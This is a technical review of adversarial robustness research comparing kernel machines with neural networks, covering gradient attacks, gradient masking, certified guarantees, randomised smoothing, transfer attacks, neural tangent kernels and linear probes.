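| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 17.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 29.3 |

The clearest evidence that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks comes from FashionMNIST. At a budget of 8/255, every kernel machine classifies far more images correctly than either network, and the Laplacian machines keep an accuracy of at least 66 per cent. On KMNIST, both networks outperform every kernel machine in the table at 8/255, and the Laplacian machines lead both networks only at larger budgets. The Gaussian support vector machine stays behind LeNet throughout. Whether kernel machines are more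 robust therefore depends on the dataset, the kernel and the budget.

The largest advantage belongs to Gaussian kernel logistic regression. On KMNIST at 40/255, the main text of the paper gives these accuracies:

- Gaussian kernel logistic regression: 73.4 per cent
- adversarially trained LeNet: 28.0 per cent
- adversarially trained fully connected network: 20.1 per cent
- Gaussian support vector machine: 16.2 per cent
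- Gaussian kernel ridge regression: 12.5 per cent

The figure of 16.2 per cent for the support vector machine is doubtful. Yadav and colleagues say they report the lower of two white-box results, but a table in the appendix gives 3.9 per cent under PGD at the same budget, so 16.2 per cent cannot be right for the same model.

The comparison with adversarially trained networks also needs care. Those networks were trained at budgets of 16/255 for KMNIST, 8/255 for FashionMNIST and 24/255 for QMNIST, all below the test budget of 40/255. Their training objective does not reward robustness beyond the training budget. A fairer comparison would train the networks at the test budget or test all models at the training budget.

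It is also unclear why Gaussian logistic regression does so much better than Gaussian ridge regression, since both compute weighted sums of Gaussians centered on the training points. The reason may be that gradient training stopped early. If the coefficients start at zero, the first gradient step gives each class a score based on an image's summed similarity to that class's training images, much as a linear classifier starts in the direction of the class means. Linear classifiers near that starting point have a large average distance to the boundary but may be less accurate.

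The measured accuracies fit this explanation. On FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression correctly classifies 87.0 per cent of unaltered images, less than any other model in the table, and 72.3 per cent at a perturbation size of 8/255. Measuring both accuracies during training would test the explanation directly.

Adversarial training, which penalises the slope of the score at each training point, made the Gaussian logistic regression even more robust. On KMNIST, the resulting model was 88.4 per cent accurate without an attack and 82.4 per cent accurate at 20/255. However, Yadav and colleagues departed from the usual selection rule by choosing its length scale partly for adversarial robustness. Training on FashionMNIST took about 86,000 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 720 for an adversarially trained LeNet.

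The pattern is similar for pairs of classes and under ℓ2 attacks. On FashionMNIST classes 0 and 8 (T-shirts and bags), Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network at a perturbation size of 20/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, Laplacian ridge regression did about as well as networks trained against an ℓ2 budget of 1.

### Distances for individual images

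Robust accuracy depends on how many images lie farther from the decision boundary than a given perturbation budget. Yadav and colleagues also estimated this distance for individual images by repeating the attack and halving the range of possible budgets each time. They used 388 images from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST.

For each image, the distance for kernel logistic regression was divided by the distance for an adversarially trained network. The median ratio was above 1 on all three datasets and nearly 2 on KMNIST. Adversarially trained kernel logistic regression had the largest distances overall.

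These ratios show that the kernel machines' advantage does not come from a few unusually distant images. But the FashionMNIST sample contained only images that every model classified correctly, so the comparison leaves out the kernel model's lower accuracy on unperturbed images. Each estimated distance is also an upper bound, because the attack may miss a smaller perturbation. If it does so more often for kernel machines than for networks, the ratios are too high.

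### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The two white-box attacks, PGD with 100 steps and AutoPGD (one of the four attacks in the standard AutoAttack test suite), both maximise the cross-entropy loss. Maximising this loss can work poorly when class scores are small, as they often are in kernel ridge regression, which usually learns targets of 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and eight other classes 0. An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the correct class's score down and each rival's score up, weighting each rival by its probability. The runner-up gets only 22 per cent of the weight on rivals, and the rest goes to classes that are much farther behind. Multiplying every score by ten changes no prediction but raises the runner-up's share to 99.7 per cent.

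When the scores are small, an attack therefore resembles plain descent on the top score, which failed on most of Han and Rubinstein's ten-class digits. Another attack in the AutoAttack suite uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, so running the full suite would help show how much of the measured advantage is real.

Yadav and colleagues checked their results with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. SPSA almost always found fewer adversarial examples than PGD, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. The check is weak because they averaged only 16 random directions per estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. For a linear score with 784 equal weights, a sign step based on 16 directions changes the score by only about 11 per cent as much as an exact step would.

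The check could miss a large failure of PGD. For the Laplacian support vector machine on KMNIST at 40/255, accuracy was 69.2 per cent under SPSA and 11.4 per cent under PGD, so PGD would still have passed the comparison if it had stalled and left accuracy at 60 per cent. The table for Gaussian logistic regression covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset that gave the 73.4 per cent result.

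### Random features

Random features approximate a kernel, so that a classifier does not need to compare each new input with every training point. Instead, the input is passed through m random functions, and a linear classifier is applied to their values.

For the Gaussian kernel in one dimension, a suitable function is f(x) = √2·cos(wx + c), where w comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ and c is a random shift. The average of f(x)f(z) over m such functions estimates k(x, z) with an error of order 1/√m. For the Laplacian kernel, w comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values.

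With σ = 1, about 1% of frequencies exceed 2.6 in absolute value for the Gaussian kernel and 64 for the Laplacian. Among 50,000 random frequencies, the largest is typically around 4 for the Gaussian kernel and in the tens of thousands for the Laplacian. A cosine at such a high frequency is extremely steep, but its value stays within the same narrow range as any other. A few features can therefore dominate the gradient but have little influence on the prediction after a larger step.

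Yadav and colleagues found clear gradient masking in these Laplacian classifiers. With 50,000 features, the cross-entropy loss and KMNIST images, the two attacks left these accuracies:

| ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 | 55/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.4% | 86.7% | 84.6% | 81.1% | 59.4% |
| SPSA | 89.4% | 69.5% | 30.1% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

SPSA does better because it measures differences over a finite step, here at most 0.001 per pixel, which limits the influence of the steepest cosines. The classifier's true robust accuracy at 20/255 is at most 8.6 per cent, although PGD alone would have made it seem one of the most robust in the study.

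The Gaussian version showed no such reversal. With 50,000 features on FashionMNIST, its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 42.9 per cent under PGD and 49.2 per cent under SPSA. LeNet's accuracy was 26.9 per cent. Full Gaussian kernel logistic regression reached 72.3 per cent, so the approximation lost part of its measured robustness.

### Does adding random features hurt robustness?

The robust accuracy of the Gaussian classifiers rose steadily with the number of random features, whichever loss they used. This seems to contradict a theorem in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022). Hassani and Javanmard study regression on random features when the number of training points, the input dimension and the number of parameters grow in proportion. They derive an exact formula for the error under attack and use it to show that having many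 more parameters than training points can make an adversarially trained model less robust.

Yadav and colleagues say their measurements call into question whether this result holds in practice. They suggest the theorem is too pessimistic because it assumes isotropic features, which vary equally in every direction. Pixels in real images do not vary this way.

However, the experiments do not test the theorem's main claim. Hassani and Javanmard analyse adversarial training for regression, while Yadav and colleagues trained their random-feature classifiers without adversarial training. The multiclass experiments used 10,000 to 60,000 features, and each of the three datasets has 60,000 training images, so the models had at most about one feature per training image and were not heavily overparametrised. The two-class experiments used more features (20,000) than training images (roughly 12,000),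 but they also did not use adversarial training.

Both results could be true. Adding features to an ordinarily trained model brings it closer to the full kernel machine and reduces random fluctuations in its score that an attacker could exploit. In adversarial training, the number of features also affects how well the model fits perturbed training points and how well that fit carries over to new data. A direct test would be to adversarially train random-feature models with increasing numbers of features, well past the number of training images.

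As the number of Laplacian features grew, robust accuracy varied erratically with the squared loss but increased with the cross-entropy loss, even under the SPSA attack.

### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary kernel treats all directions in the input space alike. A recursive feature machine learns which directions matter by replacing the distance between x and z with the length of √M·(x − z), where M is a matrix. Training starts with the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary kernel, and repeats two steps:

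- fit a kernel ridge regression with the current M
- replace M with the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training points, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score

If the gradient is (3, 1) at every training point, the new M has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). It multiplies distances along (3, 1) by √10 (about 3.2) and reduces perpendicular distances to zero. This can improve accuracy by removing irrelevant variation, but it also makes the kernel more sensitive in the direction an attacker would choose.

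Yadav and colleagues say these machines are nearly as robust as the kernels they start from. Their results show a larger loss on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both models in this table use a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 0.05.

| ℓ∞ budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernel | 62.6% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| Recursive feature machine | 82.5% | 56.6% | 36.1% | 21.3% | 9.8% |

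Learning the directions added 20 points of ordinary accuracy. The machine was still ahead at a perturbation of 2/255 but was 10 points behind at 4/255. More rounds of training also made Laplacian machines less robust. Among the models selected for ordinary accuracy, however, the Gaussian recursive feature machine was the most robust on SVHN, while Laplacian ridge regression only matched the fully connected network.

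### Photographs and tabular records

Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10, the hardest image dataset in the study. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as airplane and frog. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. Yadav and colleagues also write that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, which these results contradict.

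The attack on the phishing, bank-marketing and census (Adult) records was CaFA, which keeps each record valid. The table compares the percentage accuracy of a fully connected network with that of kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine (RFM) after the final step of the attack.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Ridge regression | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 | 94.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
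| Phishing | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| Phishing | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 0 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| Adult | 0 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 80.8 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| Adult | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

A different type of model is best on each of the three datasets: the recursive feature machine on Phishing, ridge regression on Bank Marketing and the network on Adult. The Bank Marketing result is less impressive than it looks, because about 88 per cent of customers in the full dataset belong to one class. A classifier that always predicted that class would be nearly as accurate as ridge regression and completely robust.

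The figures are also hard to compare because each covers only the attacked records that satisfy the validity rules, and these records can differ between models and budgets. At an intermediate stage, the network's accuracy on Bank Marketing rises under attack from 87.8 to 90.3 per cent, which could not happen on a fixed set of records.

The study is a preprint. Its authors acknowledge that it covers only datasets on which kernel machines are competitive and that it offers no theoretical guarantee. Its best-supported result is that, on FashionMNIST, several ordinarily trained kernel machines withstood the same gradient attacks much better than ordinarily trained neural networks.

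### Length scale, smoothness and the penalty

Yadav and colleagues also varied the settings of kernel ridge regression. With a Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, but sometimes lower accuracy without an attack. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and varied with the dataset. A stronger ridge penalty improved robust accuracy under large perturbations on the three greyscale image datasets, but reduced accuracy without an attack. It gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

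They also tested Matérn kernels, which range from the Laplacian kernel to the smooth Gaussian. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but there was no clear pattern on FashionMNIST.

The effect of the length scale seems to conflict with the guaranteed radius derived from the function norm, because that radius shrinks with the length scale if the norm stays fixed. In the earlier example of two training points, retraining changed the norm but did not move the boundary. With other data, retraining can also move the boundary. One example has three training points, with (2, 0) and (−2, 0) labelled +1 and (0, −0.2) labelled −1. A Gaussian kernel classifier without b is fitted so that its scores at these points equal their labels. As before, a larger γ means a shorter length scale.

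| γ | Function norm | Smallest guaranteed radius | Smallest true ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 694 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

With a very wide kernel, the boundary is almost a straight line and must pass through the narrow gap between the negative point and the line joining the positive ones. With a narrow kernel, the nearest training point determines the class, so the boundary lies about halfway between points of opposite classes. As the kernel narrows, the true distance to the boundary grows tenfold. The guaranteed radius first grows because the norm falls sharply, then shrinks because the norm levels off while the length scale keeps falling. A shorter length scale can therefore make a classifier more robust even as the guarantee gets worse.

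Raising γ can also make the attack less effective, as in Han and Rubinstein's digit tests. In their two-feature toy example, raising γ from 100 to 10,000 left every test point correctly classified, but gradient descent then moved two chosen points away from the boundary or needed many more steps to reach it. Yadav and colleagues cite this work as evidence that less smooth kernels are more robust, although a better attack succeeded far more often in the ten-class tests.

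The experiments on length scale used only PGD, so they don't show whether a shorter length scale moves the decision boundary farther from the test images or makes PGD less effective. A search along straight lines from each test image to training images of other classes needs no gradients. If it found adversarial examples within the perturbation budget that PGD had missed, part of the measured gain from a shorter length scale would be due to PGD's failure to find them.

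## How these results carried over to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, so the distance formula doesn't apply to it directly. Close to a given input x, however, the score of a differentiable network is nearly linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

For a deep network, the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of the weight vector w in a linear approximation of the score f near x. Attacks based on this approximation work well on networks, but they are exact only when f is linear.

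### DeepFool repeats the distance formula

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the ℓ2 distance formula to the linear approximation, moves the input accordingly and repeats the calculation at the new point. Each step is

−f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

The attack stops when the predicted class changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class from differences in scores and gradients, as in softmax regression, and steps towards the nearest boundary. For other norms, it uses the dual norm of the gradient.

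For the nonlinear score f(x) = x₁x₂ − 1, the input (3, 3) has a score of 8 and a gradient of (3, 3). The attack's first step leads to (1.67, 1.67), where the score is still 1.78. The next two steps lead to (1.13, 1.13) and (1.01, 1.01), and the attack converges to the boundary point (1, 1), at a distance of 2.83 from the input. The boundary point (2.62, 0.38) is closer, at 2.65, but the attack never reaches it because every step follows the diagonal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

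On real networks, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the attacks available in 2015. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. For the fast gradient sign method, ε was set to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90 per cent of the images.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy's optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
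| LeNet, MNIST | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Network In Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19 | 4.7 | not reported |

DeepFool and Szegedy's much slower search gave nearly the same estimates, which suggests that both come close to the smallest perturbation, though both could miss it. The CIFAR-10 estimates are near the 4 per cent that Fawzi and colleagues measured for a linear support vector machine on airplanes and automobiles. The comparison is rough because the networks had to separate ten classes rather than two, but it provides no evidence that extra layers made these classifiers more robust.

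### Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step

Under an ℓ∞ budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small sign steps and projects the result back into the permitted region after each one. On a two-class linear model, it reaches the same point as a single full-size sign step, so any difference between the two attacks on a deep network comes from curvature.

Mądry and colleagues measured this gap on networks that they had trained against PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy.

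| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| One sign step | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, one short run (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| PGD, strongest version | 89.3 | 45.8 |

The strongest version used 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the original image was negative, which is impossible in a linear model.

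A single hidden unit is enough to produce such a case. Let the input be one number x, with the score

f(x) = 0.5 + x − 10·max(0, x − 0.1)

At x = 0 the slope of the score is +1, so a gradient attack with a budget of 0.3 moves to −0.3, where the score is 0.2 and the prediction is still correct. At +0.3 the score is −1.2 and the prediction is wrong. PGD reaches that point only if it starts above 0.1, which a random start within the budget does one time in three. Five random starts all miss it 13 per cent of the time, and twenty almost never do.

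The same failure affects training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single sign step at large perturbation budgets, the networks withstood that step but had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for one step to be adequate.

Another failure has a direct counterpart in linear models. A linear classifier trained against too large a budget ends with zero weights, and small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image. Larger networks of the same design learned to resist the attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had anticipated this difference in 2014. A network with enough hidden units can produce a score that is flat around each training point and still differs between classes, which a linear model cannot do.

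*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to it, as Yadav and colleagues' 2026 tests of a WideResNet on FashionMNIST showed. The 2017 CIFAR-10 results show that adversarial training helps, but networks trained this way still lost almost half their accuracy under attack.

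### Guarantees from a limit on the slope

For a linear classifier, dividing the score by the dual norm of w gives both a guarantee and the exact distance. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a guarantee for curved scores by dividing by the steepest slope nearby. In the two-class case, suppose the dual norm of the gradient is at most L everywhere within a distance R of x. A perturbation δ of size at most R then changes the score by at most L‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of

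min( |f(x)| / L, R )

L is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change in that region. A larger R extends the region the guarantee can cover but usually raises L, so the method searches for the best R. With several classes, it uses the gap between two class scores and the slope of that gap.

The gradient of the score x₁x₂ − 1 at any point has length equal to that point's distance from the origin, so within a radius R of (3, 3) its length is at most 4.24 + R. The best choice, R = 1.41, guarantees that the decision boundary is at least 1.41 away in ℓ2 distance. DeepFool's perturbation gives an upper bound of 2.83, and the true distance is 2.65. Using a limit on the gradient's length over the whole plane would guarantee nothing, because that length grows without bound.

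The quickest way to get a global bound on how much a network can stretch its input is to multiply the maximum stretch factors of its layers, but this bound can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every positive input unchanged, but the bound is 10 × 10 = 100, so the guaranteed distance is a hundredth of what it could be.

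Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global limits on networks with one hidden layer. The guarantee from the global limit averaged between 13 and 69 per cent of the local one, depending on the dataset and the form of regularisation. They expected global limits to be too coarse for deeper networks, but their local calculation also requires rapidly more computation as layers are added. For Gaussian kernel classifiers, their local bound was loose because it bounds the contribution of each pair of training points separately.

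They also turned the idea into a training penalty on the squared differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training points. On MNIST, this improved both the guarantees and the measured distances, with similar or better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, results for one-hidden-layer networks were mixed. In a 32-layer network, the penalty raised the estimated distances by a factor of two to three and slightly lowered accuracy, but those estimates came from attacks and are not guarantees.

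### Randomised smoothing

A slope bound requires access to the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee that needs only its answers. Their smoothed classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, asks the original classifier for a class, and returns the class that this procedure gives most often. With two classes, if the winning class has probability p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

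σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof is based on the original classifier that would make the smoothed one easiest to fool. This classifier is wrong on a region that has probability 1 − p under noise centred at x, and the worst such region is the one that becomes most likely when the noise is centred at x + δ. Shifting the centre multiplies the noise density by a factor that grows in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, and the worst original classifier is linear. For this classifier, moving x by δ lowers the probability of a correct answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below the guaranteed radius.

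If the original classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and the radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, −4) and a score of 5, the distance is 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 in the input adds normal noise with standard deviation 2.5 to the score, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(2) = 0.977, and the radius is 0.5 · 2 = 1.

The guarantee is consistent with the earlier finding that random noise is a poor test of worst-case robustness. A classifier that withstands noise of a given length may still fail under an attack of the same length. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, while the guaranteed radius is typically a small multiple of 0.5.

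For a network, we can only estimate p by sampling. If the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.8σ, even if the true distance is much greater.

Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, where random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within the given radius changes the label.

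| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

No other certification method had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. But an attacker who spreads a change of ℓ2 size 0.5 evenly over the image's 150,528 values can shift each value by only about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee is therefore much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

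### Perturbations that transfer between models

If networks behave partly like linear models, a perturbation made for one model should often fool another trained on the same task. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax regression and a radial-basis-function network on digits that had fooled a maxout network.

| Second model | Same wrong class as maxout, all digits that fooled maxout | Same wrong class, only where both were wrong |
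|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| Radial-basis-function network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the columns shows that softmax regression misclassified about 65 per cent of these digits and the radial-basis-function network about 29 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, and that different samples of the data produce similar weights. They accepted that this explains only part of the transfer. Some agreement could also arise because certain digits look alike, so a control with other perturbations of the same size would have strengthened the evidence.

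Charles and colleagues proved that adversarial perturbations along the maximum-margin direction must transfer between linear classifiers that separate the same data. This result about direction holds, but their claim that one fixed length works for every such classifier and every training point is false. Suppose (0, 1) and (10, 2) have label +1 and (0, −1) has label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (0, 1). A classifier with w = (1, 0.1) and b = 0 also separates the points. Moving (0, 1) down by 1 reaches its boundary, but (10, 2) must move down by 102, although the nearest boundary point is only 10.1 away. Bringing the second weight closer to zero increases the required length without limit.

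Charles and colleagues prove that when two linear classifiers are trained on separate samples from the same distribution, with high probability one direction fools both on a large subset of the data. If each training set has 60,000 points, 5 per cent of them have a value of y·f(x) below 1, and the largest weight length times the largest input length is 10, the theorem covers at least 76 per cent of each set. With 1,000 points and the same constants, it guarantees nothing. For certain two-layer networks, they also find a direction that fools both the networks and linear classifiers, although a direction that fools linear classifiers need not fool the networks.

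*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared several kinds of model on MNIST, mostly using adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. A linear support vector machine misclassified 91.43 per cent of the examples made for logistic regression. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying 38.27 per cent of the examples made for a deep network but only between 0.82 and about 12 per cent of those made for other kinds of model. The lowest figure may understate the risk, because the examples made for decision trees had perturbations only about a tenth as large as the rest.

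Papernot and colleagues also trained models of the same kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions more than 94 per cent of the time, and between deep networks at least 49 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that linear models learn nearly the same weights from different samples. After 800 queries to each target, examples made on a substitute logistic regression fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19 per cent of inputs and one hosted by Google on 88.94 per cent.

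Adversarial training makes transfer attacks from ordinary models much less effective. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0 per cent accuracy on PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy, almost the same as without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent on examples from a separately trained robust copy, and to 50.0 per cent under the same seven-step attack on the network itself. A defence tested only on examples from an ordinary model can therefore look much stronger than it is.

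### Very wide networks as kernel machines

A network is nonlinear in its weights as well as its inputs. Very wide networks come close to a second kind of linearity, in which the score is a linear function of the weights. If w₀ is the vector of starting weights and training changes them only slightly,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient here is with respect to the weights. It acts as a fixed feature vector φ(x), with one entry per weight, and training fits a linear model to these features. The dot product of two such vectors is a kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

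k(x, z) = ∇_w f(x; w₀)·∇_w f(z; w₀)

With suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, a network's neural tangent kernel stays constant during training as the width tends to infinity. In this limit, called the lazy regime, training with squared loss amounts to kernel regression. The score that an attacker tries to change is still nonlinear in the input x, so this result differs from the 2014 linear explanation of adversarial examples.

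Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the neural tangent kernel to calculate adversarial examples before training any network. The kernel and the training data determine the average prediction of an infinitely wide network at every stage of training. The gradient of this prediction with respect to the input gives the direction for a sign step. They compared the kernel's perturbations with those for wide two-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks, and found that the kernel's perturbations also fooled the trained networks. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data could therefore compute these perturbations without access to the weights.

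The kernel also shows the order in which a wide network learns. The eigenvectors of the matrix of kernel values between training points are patterns that training fits independently of one another. After time t at learning rate η, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ηst) of a pattern with eigenvalue s, so it fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. When it has fitted 86 per cent of a pattern with eigenvalue 100, it has fitted only 2 per cent of one with eigenvalue 1.

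Tsilivis and Kempe treated each pattern as a feature that can classify images by itself, and measured its accuracy with and without an attack. The features that kept some accuracy under attack mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so wide networks learn them first. Many features learned later were accurate on unaltered images but useless under attack. Similarly, a linear boundary tilts into low-variance directions only late in training or under a weak penalty. However, keeping only the robust features of an ordinarily trained model did not make it robust.

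*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result for regression. Wide networks in the lazy regime achieve the best possible rate of error under attack for functions of a given smoothness when training stops early, whereas the error under attack diverges for the minimum-norm function that fits every training target exactly. This supports the suggestion that early stopping contributed to the robustness of Yadav and colleagues' logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel, although the theorem covers neither that kernel nor classification. It also assumes a fixed number of features, while the linear theory is most informative when that number is large.

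Classification needs a separate theory because the logistic loss has no minimum on separable data. The weights keep growing and may eventually move too far from w₀ for the linear approximation to hold. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks stay in the lazy regime with classification losses.

Networks in ordinary use often leave the lazy-training regime, and their tangent kernels change substantially as they train. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel changes faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, gives much more weight to robust features, and settles sooner. A fixed kernel can predict weaknesses of a wide, lazily trained network, but it leaves out the change that makes an adversarially trained network robust. How much the theory leaves out is still disputed. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural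 Tangent Kernel*, challenges the view that infinite width must freeze hidden activations and that great depth must make the kernel's predictions trivial.

### Rival explanations of vulnerability

Researchers have not settled on one cause of adversarial examples in networks. Tsilivis and Kempe list near-linear behaviour, the large number of input features, insufficient model capacity and spurious correlations in the data. They say many researchers think networks rely on features that predict the label well but that small perturbations can reverse, much like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The 2026 argument about the dimension of each class's set of inputs, mentioned earlier, is a more recent competing explanation.

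These explanations can overlap. Linearity over a short distance explains why an attack with one gradient step often succeeds, but adversarially trained networks can be nearly linear at small perturbation budgets and still resist attack. Adversarial training must remove fragile features, and Mądry and colleagues' results with small networks suggest that this requires capacity. None of this evidence identifies a single cause for all the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

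### Linear probes

Logistic regression also has a use inside deep networks. A linear probe is a logistic regression that researchers fit to the activations of one layer, the numbers that the layer passes on when the network processes an input. Its labels might record whether a text is in French or whether a statement is true. If h(x) is the vector of activations, the probe's score is

w·h(x) + b

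High accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear function can recover the label from that layer, but not that the network uses this information.

The distance formula is exact for changes to the activations h. If the probe's score is 4 and w has length 2, the smallest ℓ2 change to h that reaches the boundary has length 2. This distance matters to researchers who edit activations directly. The robust logistic loss also applies unchanged if the budget limits the size of the edit.

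An attacker usually controls the input x and can change the activations h(x) only through the network's nonlinear layers. Similarly, a kernel classifier is linear in features that the attacker can change only through the input. If a change to the input can move the activations by at most 50 times its own size, an activation distance of 2 from the decision boundary guarantees only that the input distance is at least 0.04. The true input distance could be much larger, because there may be no input that produces the activations at the nearest boundary point. For text, the smallest possible change is often replacing one token (a word or part of a word), so a small Euclidean budget may not describe the attacker at all.

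Activation distances are also hard to compare between layers or networks. Doubling every activation and halving w leaves each prediction unchanged but doubles the distance. Goodfellow and colleagues met this problem when they trained networks against perturbations of hidden layers. In networks with unbounded units, the activations grew very large during training, which made the fixed perturbations relatively small but did not necessarily make the networks harder to fool through their inputs. An attacker who can search over inputs may find one that evades a probe even if the probe has a large margin in activation space. Testers therefore need to attack the probe and the network together, through the input.
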